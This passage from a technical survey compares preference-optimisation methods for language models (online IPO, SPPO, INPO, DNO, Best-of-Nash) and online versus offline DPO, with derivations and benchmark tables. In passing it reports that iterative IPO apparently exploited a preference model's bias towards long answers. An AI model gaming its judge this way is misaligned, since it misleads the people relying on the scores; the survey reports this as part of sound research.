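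$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference policy.

| Method | Loss on a pair | Reference $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | SFT model or $\pi_t$ |
| Online IPO, IPO-MD | $\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | SFT model |
| SPPO | $\sum_{y}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\rho(y)}-\frac{\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2}{\beta}\right)^2$ | $\pi_t$ |
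| INPO | $\left(m-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$ | mixture of $\pi_t$ and the SFT model |
| DNO, in theory | $-\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\pi_t$ |
| DNO, in practice | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | $\pi_t$ |

$\hat P$ is an estimated win rate, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' win rates against $\pi_t$.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Guo and colleagues had already used IPO for online training, as one of three interchangeable losses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that this online version of IPO aims at a Nash policy, although the loss was not designed with games in mind.

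IPO pulls the winner's log-ratio margin over the loser towards $1/(2\beta)$. If 70% of labels favour $y$ over $y'$, the other 30% pull the margin the opposite way, so the average target is $0.2/\beta$. In general, it is $(P(y\succ y')-1/2)/\beta$. But each response has only one log-ratio, so no set of log-ratios can match the targets of all three pairs in a cycle. The least-squares compromise gives each response its average target over the responses it was paired with. When both responses in every pair are sampled from the current policy, the resulting log-ratio is $(P(y\succ\pi)-1/2)/\beta$, plus a constant that all responses share.

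In the three-response cycle from Munos and colleagues, for example, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ only 36.3% of the time. But $y_1$ wins 51.5% of comparisons against a policy that produces all three responses equally often, while $y_2$ wins 48.5%. Online IPO therefore favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ at first, as self-play would. As $y_1$ becomes more common, the win rate of $y_2$ rises and online IPO starts to favour $y_2$ instead.

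Under online IPO, the policy stops changing at the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game behind Nash-MD. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in that game. IPO uses both responses in each update, which can make the gradient less noisy.

Online DPO and online IPO generally converge to different policies. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and $\beta=1$. Online IPO settles at a log-probability margin of 0.4, which gives A 60% of the probability, while online DPO settles at $\log 9\approx2.2$, which gives A 90%. If everyone prefers A, online IPO stops at 62%, while online DPO keeps moving towards 100%. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the methods converge to the same policy only if preferences are evenly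 split.

The two methods differ less than this suggests, because they use different scales for $\beta$. The sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4 around zero, so when no preference is far from 50%, online DPO ends up close to online IPO with $\beta/4$. If A is preferred 55% of the time, the margins are $0.2007/\beta$ for DPO and $0.2/\beta$ for IPO with $\beta/4$. Online DPO with labels from a preference model therefore also responds to cycles, at least mild ones.

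IPO-MD borrows another idea from Nash-MD, drawing both responses from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, $\pi^{1-\alpha}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$, and leaves the loss unchanged. It has the same fixed point as the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD with the same $\alpha$. Mixing that fixed point with the reference once more gives the exact equilibrium for a KL strength of $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. As in Nash-MD, the practical version mixes the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time.

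Calandriello and colleagues tested the methods on article summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on human comparisons, labelled the pairs for online IPO, IPO-MD, DPO, SLiC and Nash-MD. The team tried five KL strengths for each method, compared checkpoints throughout training, and repeated the best configuration with three seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 60.8% of the time, Nash-MD's 62.1% of the time, and those of a policy-gradient baseline with a reward model 79.1% of the time. IPO-MD did about as well as online IPO.

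Online IPO and online DPO used the same annotator, the same kind of soft labels and fresh responses from their own policies, so the 60.8% is good evidence for the IPO loss on this task. It is weaker evidence for the Nash objective, because the six methods form a single order with no cycle, and beating five rivals does not show that a method is close to unbeatable.

### SPPO: regression on win rates

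IPO and DPO constrain only the margin, while SPPO sets a target for each response. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the self-play update and take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\frac{P(y\succ\pi_t)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

REBEL and IPO remove $\log Z$ by subtracting one response's log-ratio from another's. SPPO instead replaces $\log Z$ with the constant $1/(2\beta)$ and fits each log-ratio by least squares. A response that wins more than half its comparisons should become more likely, one that wins fewer than half less likely, and one that wins exactly half should keep the same probability.

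DPO gives the same loss when the log-ratios are $+2$ and $-3$ as when they are $-10$ and $-15$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a certain win for the chosen response, SPPO's targets for a single pair are $+5$ and $-5$, so its loss is $9+4=13$ in the first case and $225+100=325$ in the second.

The constant is a crude substitute for $\log Z$ at the step size used in the experiments, $\eta=1{,}000$ (or $\beta=0.001$). Suppose the preference model ranks all responses in a fixed order with complete certainty. The win rates of the policy's own responses are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\log Z$ is about 993, while the constant is 500. An exact update would raise only responses that win more than 99.3% of the time, but SPPO raises all those that win more than 50% of the time. At a win rate of 80%, its target log-ratio is $+300$, which no realistic run gets near. Training therefore mostly pushes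 each response up or down in proportion to its win rate minus one half, much as in the first round of REBEL's Llama 3 run. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a semi-online policy gradient.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was trained for three rounds, each on a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts. The policy generated five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores were used for training. PairRM's preferences need not be transitive, so its labels could in principle contain cycles.

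| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Iterative DPO, rounds 1–3 | 23.8%, 24.2%, 22.3% | 20.4%, 24.5%, 23.4% | 2,189 after round 3 |
| Iterative IPO, rounds 1–3 | 23.8%, 21.1%, 20.1% | 20.8%, 23.4%, 22.5% | 2,760 after round 3 |
| Iterative DPO by Snorkel | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| SPPO, rounds 1–3 | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% | 23.5%, 27.6%, 31.0% | 2,163 after round 3 |

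SPPO's final LC win rate of 28.53% is 6.2 points above the team's own iterative DPO. But the company Snorkel had trained the same starting model with three rounds of iterative DPO and the same annotator, and its model is only 2.1 points behind SPPO. The two iterative DPO models differ by about 4 points, so the implementation of iterative DPO mattered more than the choice between SPPO and Snorkel's version.

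SPPO preserved other abilities better. Accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems rose from 41.9% to 42.7% with SPPO, but fell to 32.3% with the SPPO team's own iterative DPO and to 36.8% in Snorkel's model. SPPO also raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%.

Precise win rates were unnecessary. When Wu and colleagues estimated them from only the chosen and rejected responses instead of all five, the final LC win rate was 28.3%. Iterative IPO got worse with every round, although it had worked well in summarisation. When PairRM was the judge, however, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

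### INPO: a moving reference and no win-rate estimates

Comparing every response with every other takes 28 comparisons for eight responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this with IPO's averaging trick. Their method, INPO, aims each round at

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

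where $\beta$ is the price of leaving the SFT model and $1/\eta$ the price of leaving the latest policy. The loss is the squared difference between $m$ and $\eta/2$, with the mixture $\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\beta}$ as the reference. Nash-MD uses the same mixture but has to sample from it. INPO samples from $\pi_t$ and needs only the two models' log-probabilities for the resulting text, which are easy to compute.

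At one extreme, $\beta=0$, the reference resets completely every round. At the other, $\eta\beta=1$, the reference is the SFT model alone, and a fully trained round gives the best reply to the latest policy. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated best replies are unstable. They prove that, with exact updates and a suitable step size, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, as it does for Nash-MD.

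The derivation requires two independent responses from $\pi_t$ and labels that sometimes disagree. The experiments instead sampled eight responses per prompt from the policy and trained on the winner and loser of a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons. This selection breaks the equality between the loss and the Nash update, because the opponents are no longer typical of the policy's responses.

Zhang and colleagues trained Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 8B SFT model in two runs of three rounds each, one with a reward model as annotator and the other with a preference model.

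| Method | Annotator | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 16.0% | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8 |

INPO's lead over iterative DPO is much larger than the usual variation between seeds. On six academic tests, INPO averaged 60.0%, iterative DPO 58.8% and the SFT model 55.5%, so chat improved without a loss of other abilities.

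Preference cycles can't explain all of INPO's lead over iterative DPO. The reward model scores each response separately, so its labels contain no cycles, but INPO still led by 9.3 points in LC win rate when both methods used them. Switching to the preference model raised INPO's LC win rate by 5.0 points and iterative DPO's by 0.2. On Arena-Hard, the switch helped iterative DPO more (5.4 points, against 3.1 for INPO), so better labels seem to help both methods.

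The moving reference is a likely cause of the lead. Dong and colleagues' recipe for iterative DPO keeps the SFT model as the reference in every round, whereas repeated resets let the policy move much further. When Zhang and colleagues set INPO's $\beta$ to zero, making the latest policy the only reference, the LC win rate was still 35.4% with the reward model and 41.6% with the preference model. Running iterative DPO with a full reset on the same pairs would show how much of the lead comes from the squared loss. The size of the lead also depends on the strength of the baseline, since Dong and colleagues reported 31.3% for their own iterative DPO model.

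Nan and colleagues' later experiments fit this reading, because INPO at its default step size also beat XPO there, on labels without cycles.

### DNO in theory and in practice

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a response's win rate against the current policy as its reward and trains with soft labels. If one response beats the policy 80% of the time and another 40%, the difference in reward is $\Delta=0.4$, and the loss trains the policy to predict a preference of $\sigma(0.4)\approx0.60$ for the better one. The policy does so when its margin is $0.4/\beta$, which is exactly the margin the self-play update requires.

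If every round were exact, the average policy would converge as in SPO, and each new policy would beat its predecessor by a margin that depends on how far it moved:

$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\ge\frac12+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

When preferences are cyclic, each new policy can beat its predecessor even as training returns to earlier policies, so these wins are weaker evidence of progress than they seem.

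The practical version replaces the soft labels with hard ones. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference $\Delta$ is at most 1 and $\sigma(\Delta)$ is at most 0.73, far below a hard label of 1. Rosset and colleagues bring the soft labels closer to hard ones by multiplying the win rates and $\beta$ by the same constant, which leaves the target policy unchanged, and by keeping only pairs with a large $\Delta$. The constant has to be 5.9 to turn a difference of 0.5 into a label of 95%. A loss with $\beta=0.1$ then corresponds to a true $\beta$ of about 0.017.

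A round of practical DNO works like this:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes one.
2. GPT-4 Turbo sees all six together and gives each a score of up to 6.
3. Responses that score 5 or 6 can be chosen ones. Each forms a pair with every response that scores at least two points less, or one point less if the policy wrote the chosen response.
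4. Pairs from earlier rounds join the new ones, up to 30% of the last round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before.
5. The policy trains on the result for one pass with the DPO loss and $\pi_t$ as the reference.

Practical DNO is iterative DPO with a reset reference, teacher responses, a margin filter and some reuse of old pairs. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), which proposes another Nash method, also classifies practical DNO as an iterative version of DPO.

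Nash methods were originally motivated by cyclic preferences, but the scoring step removes these from the training pairs. The six scores for a prompt rank its six responses, apart from ties, so the pairs cannot form a cycle. Any gains from practical DNO in these experiments therefore did not come from handling cyclic preferences.

The starting model was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The table includes AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

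| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO, UltraFeedback pairs | 19.5% | 18.2% | 7.38 |
| Teacher's response always chosen | 16.2% | 16.1% | 7.55 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 21.6% | 19.2% | 7.46 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 7.48 |
| Pairs from all three DNO rounds, one offline pass | 18.6% | 18.3% | 7.70 |
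| DNO, six rounds, ten times the prompts | 33.1% | 34.4% | 6.97 |

The DNO paper's headline result is a rise in win rate from 7% to 33%, which compares a raw starting figure with a length-corrected final one. The win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1% with the correction and from 7.0% to 34.4% without it. This result came from the largest run, which used about 600,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison on UltraFeedback, DNO led offline DPO by 3.1 points with the correction and 6.8 without.

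Additional rounds seem to have helped more than additional prompts. After three rounds, the large run was at 21.8%, no better than the small one, and most of the later gain came in the fifth round, when it rose from 22.9% to 32.1%. On MT-Bench, however, the score after six rounds was barely above the starting model's.

An offline pass over the pooled pairs from DNO's three rounds is a useful control. It started from the original model, and the resulting model's LC win rate was four points lower than DNO's. That difference probably comes from the order of training and the resetting of the reference model, though the offline model scored higher on MT-Bench.

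### An independent re-implementation of DNO

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt practical DNO from its description and tried it on two newer starting models, with GPT-4o replacing GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and annotator. They followed the recipe closely, but relaxed the margin to one point only when the policy's response beat the teacher's. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. GPT-4o judged all AlpacaEval comparisons, with GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613 as opponents, so these win rates are not comparable with the others in this section.

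| Model | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | LC vs GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 35.5% | 50.9% |
| with offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% |
| with DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% |
| with DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| with DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 55.2% |
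| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| with offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% |
| with DNO, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% |

Both models improved a great deal, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama overtook the 70-billion-parameter one on this test. DNO's lead over offline DPO is harder to interpret because the two methods used different data. Offline DPO learned from UltraFeedback's existing responses, which 2023-era models wrote and GPT-4 rated, whereas DNO had fresh responses, GPT-4o's own answers and GPT-4o's ratings. Tsai and colleagues note that they did not run offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates, which would have controlled for this difference.

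An open-weight model can serve as the annotator. With Llama 3.1 70B as annotator, the smaller Llama reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, or 62% of the original gain. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model reached 16.3%, or 82% of the gain. The team did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs, so the results do not show whether an open-weight model can write those too. Supervised fine-tuning before DNO made little difference to Llama (44.9%) but lowered Mistral's result (12.6%).

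To see which parts of the recipe matter, Tsai and colleagues removed them one at a time in a separate set of Llama runs.

| Version | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | LC vs GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% | 69.5% |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 55.4% |
| Teacher's response always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 50.3% |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 60.2% |
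| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% |

Each change lowered the LC win rate against GPT-4o by 6 to 9 points. The version without earlier pairs started from a fine-tuned checkpoint and scored 9.9 points below the matching run with earlier pairs. That is a surprisingly large effect for a minor part of the recipe. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy no longer trained on the old pairs may return to behaviours that training had already penalised, but they did not check for those behaviours.

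The raw win rates, however, range only from 38.6% to 42.0%, and the full version does not have the highest. It also produced the longest responses, so its advantage in this table depends on a length correction that nobody has validated for answers this long. The evidence for earlier pairs is somewhat stronger, because the raw win rate in the matched comparison also fell, by 3.5 points.

Other settings had little effect. The LC win rate was 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2% with one, three, five and seven responses per prompt. One response did as well as five with roughly a tenth of the pairs (about 6,700 rather than 68,500). Raising the minimum score gap from one to five points cut the number of pairs from almost 149,000 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

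The run with a two-point margin in that last sweep scored 37.7%, while full DNO in the table scored 43.9% with the same margin. The sweep used different scripts and limited each round to 2,000 updates. This six-point difference between two implementations of nearly the same recipe is as large as several of the effects in the table.

Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, in 2024, on models that are now old, and do not know how much results vary between runs. GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, one of the opponents and the judge, so part of the gain may arise because the trained model's outputs resemble GPT-4o's and GPT-4o scores such outputs higher. Their SPPO and online DPO baselines finished at 31.3% and 29.9%, below the untrained model's 31.7%, but they tuned only the learning rate for these baselines and draw no conclusion about either method. They also did not test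 cyclic preferences, so the study supports the training recipe but not the game theory behind it.

A full run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs, which a small laboratory can afford.

### Solving the game without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and solves a small game for each prompt. Its method, Best-of-Nash, draws 64 responses from the SFT model, has a preference model compare every pair, computes the Nash policy over the responses by linear programming, and samples the answer from that policy. If one response beats or ties all the others, the method can return it directly, so the linear program is needed only when the best responses form a cycle.

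Their other method, Nash Mirror Descent, runs self-play with a look-ahead step over the same 64 responses and averages the policies. Such averaging is impractical for whole language models, but here a policy is a list of 64 probabilities, so the exact updates and the average require almost no computation.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the result of Best-of-Nash is at most $3\varepsilon C$ from unbeatable, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error and $C$ is the reciprocal of the probability of the rarest possible response. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The guarantee requires more than $C$ samples, which is infeasible for a language model, so the evidence for using 64 samples is experimental.

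A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the answers with reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset, and ties counted as half a win.

| Method | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On TL;DR, both methods roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the same model, which had trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback but not on TL;DR. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is about four points. Choosing the best of many samples can also improve answers without training towards an equilibrium. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses from the Mistral model without further training, the LC win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%.

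Reweighting samples at inference time requires 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt. Training requires a similar amount of computation, but only once. It can also make good responses more common, whereas reweighting alone depends on the SFT model to generate them.

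## How much fresh data gains over offline DPO, and why

Nearly every paper on online or iterative DPO reports an improvement over offline DPO, but its size depends on the baseline. Guo et al., Gao et al. and Rosset et al. mostly compared against offline DPO trained on other models' responses, which is easier to beat. Better-controlled experiments either train offline DPO on the model's own responses or give both methods the same preference labels.

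### Offline pairs from the starting model

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and online DPO and with GRPO. The offline DPO run used responses from the starting model and the same annotator as the other runs, so the runs differ mainly in how often the generating model's weights are updated.

For mathematics, the annotator was an answer checker, and each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The scores are averages over 50 attempts at each test problem.

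| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, and the best and worst responses to each request formed a pair.

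| Method | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 21.3% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6% | 59.4% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7% | 60.7% | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

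Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement, gaining 6.3 points to online DPO's 11.3 on Math500, and 25.9 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Semi-online DPO was close to online DPO on most measures, so refreshing the data occasionally gave most of the benefit. The size of online DPO's lead over offline DPO depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, it was 23.4 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 12.2 with GPT-4o.

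The chat results isolate the effect of fresh data better than the mathematics results, because all the chat DPO runs used the same $\beta$ and learning rate and kept the starting model as the reference. On mathematics, only the online and semi-online runs reset the reference. This weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may account for some of their five-point lead on Math500.

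The chat experiment's 1,500 updates went through its 1,000 prompts about 48 times. Lanchantin and colleagues used held-out prompts to choose the best checkpoint of every run, so training for too long did not hurt offline DPO. But such a small pool of prompts may still favour refreshing the answers, because an improved policy gives new answers to an old prompt.

Refreshing the data mattered more than the choice of loss. GRPO scored slightly below online DPO on most measures but above it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's.

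The improvement was also specific to the task. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for chat alone. (The paper's AlpacaEval figures for this comparison seem to contain a copying error, since two of them are identical to Arena-Hard scores in its main results.)

### The same preference labels for both methods

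Often there is no ready-made annotator, only a fixed set of human preferences, so an online method must first train a reward model on them. It is not obvious why this extra step should help, because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF end at the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and every optimisation is exact. This holds however few preferences there are and whichever responses they cover.

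Their experiments on TL;DR summaries contradict the theorem's prediction. They trained Pythia reward models on the same pairs and from the same SFT checkpoint as offline DPO, adding only one linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and paired the ones that the reward model scored highest and lowest. DPO on these new pairs, with the same settings and number of updates, beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points. The lead was about the same when they used only a fraction of the preference data.

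Swamy and colleagues call this online DPO, but it is one round of iterative DPO because the policy generates all the summaries before the first update. When the round starts from the SFT model, it removes the initial distribution shift but not the gradual one. The lead over offline DPO must therefore come from the reward model's labels, the selection from 25 samples or the removal of the initial shift.

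A further experiment by Swamy and colleagues helps to separate these causes. They replaced the original pairs, which came from many different models, with pairs that the SFT model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. A round starting from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO, so the reward model and the larger number of samples gave no net advantage. A round starting from the offline DPO model still improved on that model. As in Lanchantin and colleagues' results, further gains required responses from an updated model once the offline pairs came from the starting model.

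### Five explanations tested at equal KL divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues examined several possible causes of the gap in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline training used these labels directly. For online training, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the labels and used it to judge new responses. The policies also had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the IPO loss.

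Runs of the same length can end at very different distances from the SFT model, so the team compared policies at equal KL divergence from it. For both methods, the true win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at a given distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with its largest leads on summaries and helpfulness. The online results came from one group of settings, while the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, penalties and training lengths.

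Online training might do better because it uses more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online policy, but the shuffled pairs improved little on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Slight shuffling did no harm, which fits DPO's tolerance of responses that are a few updates old.

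The quality of the offline responses did not explain the lead either. The team had the finished online policy write both responses in each pair and the large preference model label them. Offline training on these much better responses improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairing responses from an early and a late online checkpoint also worked poorly, although the two differed clearly in quality. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, so training began with text the policy might write.

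The third possible explanation was that offline policies are bad at telling better responses from worse ones. Their classification accuracy peaked at about 70%, while the separate preference models reached 70% to 90% on their training data. But a policy's accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Online policies classified the original pairs slightly worse than chance and still wrote better responses than offline policies, and among offline policies there was little correlation between accuracy and response quality.

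Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better of two responses, which does not explicitly train the model to make the worse response less likely. Online training still beat offline training except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for losses that contrast two responses.

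Using larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. The shuffled online pairs caught up faster on two of the three tasks tested at several sizes, so the variety of the data may matter more for larger models. These were all T5 models, an older design, but the chat results on Llama 3.1 show that a large gap can persist in a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

### What a separate preference model contributes

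Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that Tang and colleagues overlooked the quality of the model that labels the responses. They used 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Offline DPO trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the labelled pairs. Iterative DPO first trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs, then trained the policy for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, with eight new responses per prompt.

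The separate preference model was better than the DPO policy at picking the best and worst of several new responses. The authors therefore designed an offline method, DP3O, that uses its knowledge without generating anything. If $m$ is the log-ratio margin and $\hat p$ the preference model's probability that the chosen response is better, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}}=-q\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

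where $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the value in these experiments. If $\hat p=0.7$, then $q=0.85$ and training aims at a margin of 35. If the preference model thinks the label is probably wrong, with $\hat p=0.2$, then $q=0.6$ and the target margin is only 8. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing both margins up.

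The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model's responses and one against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Source of the labels | Existing responses | Fresh responses, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% (offline DPO) | 66.8% (policy labels its own responses) |
| Separate preference model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO), 74.3% (iterative DP3O) |

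Fresh responses and the separate preference model both helped. Without the preference model, fresh responses added 3.5 points. With it, they added 6.3 points when both versions used soft labels. The preference model added 4.7 points on existing responses and 5.9 on fresh ones. These differences are well above the sampling error of about one point for 2,500 test prompts.

DP3O closed only half of the gap here, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. It took 1.55 hours, which was 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO but more than the 0.92 hours for offline DPO. In larger experiments on UltraFeedback, DP3O raised the LC win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. Those gains are smaller than the usual variation between seeds, and the baseline figures come from Meng and colleagues rather than from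 new runs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a separate preference model learns more from the same pairs because DPO's way of representing preferences is too flexible. They trained both kinds of model on randomly assigned labels, which can only be fitted by memorising them. After three passes, the DPO policy had memorised nearly all the labels, while the preference model's accuracy was still near chance. They link this to the size of the output layer, which has about 103 million parameters in a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and about 2,000 in the corresponding preference model. The comparison of output layers is not very convincing, because the network below them is large enough to memorise labels too. But the experiment shows that DPO fits errors in the labels more readily.

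### Good judges and good writers

According to Zhang and colleagues, a policy improves more when the model labelling its responses judges them more accurately. Tang and colleagues found that the trained policy's own accuracy as a classifier is a poor guide to the quality of its responses. These claims are mostly compatible because they concern different models. An online policy can learn from an accurate labeller without becoming an accurate classifier itself.

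Swamy and colleagues compared three judges trained on the same preference pairs: an ordinary reward model, a policy trained as a classifier without a reference policy, and a DPO policy. The reward model predicted held-out preferences best and the DPO policy worst. The judges ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many summaries, and this pattern became clearer as the number of summaries grew.

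Tang and colleagues trained offline on shuffled pairs labelled by the separate preference model, and the results still fell well short of online training. Better labels cannot explain that difference, because the labels were identical. The separate model therefore explains at most part of online training's advantage, as the table above also suggests.

### The coverage argument

Offline DPO cannot check what the policy does outside its dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory on this weakness. As in REBEL's regret theorem, a quantity $C$ measures coverage. Here $C$ is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's.

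If the pairs come from the reference policy and the fitted rewards have a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ on its responses, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt\epsilon$. For offline DPO, $C$ has to cover every possible policy, but for RLHF with fresh samples it only has to cover policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest score the reward model can give. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that limit is 20.

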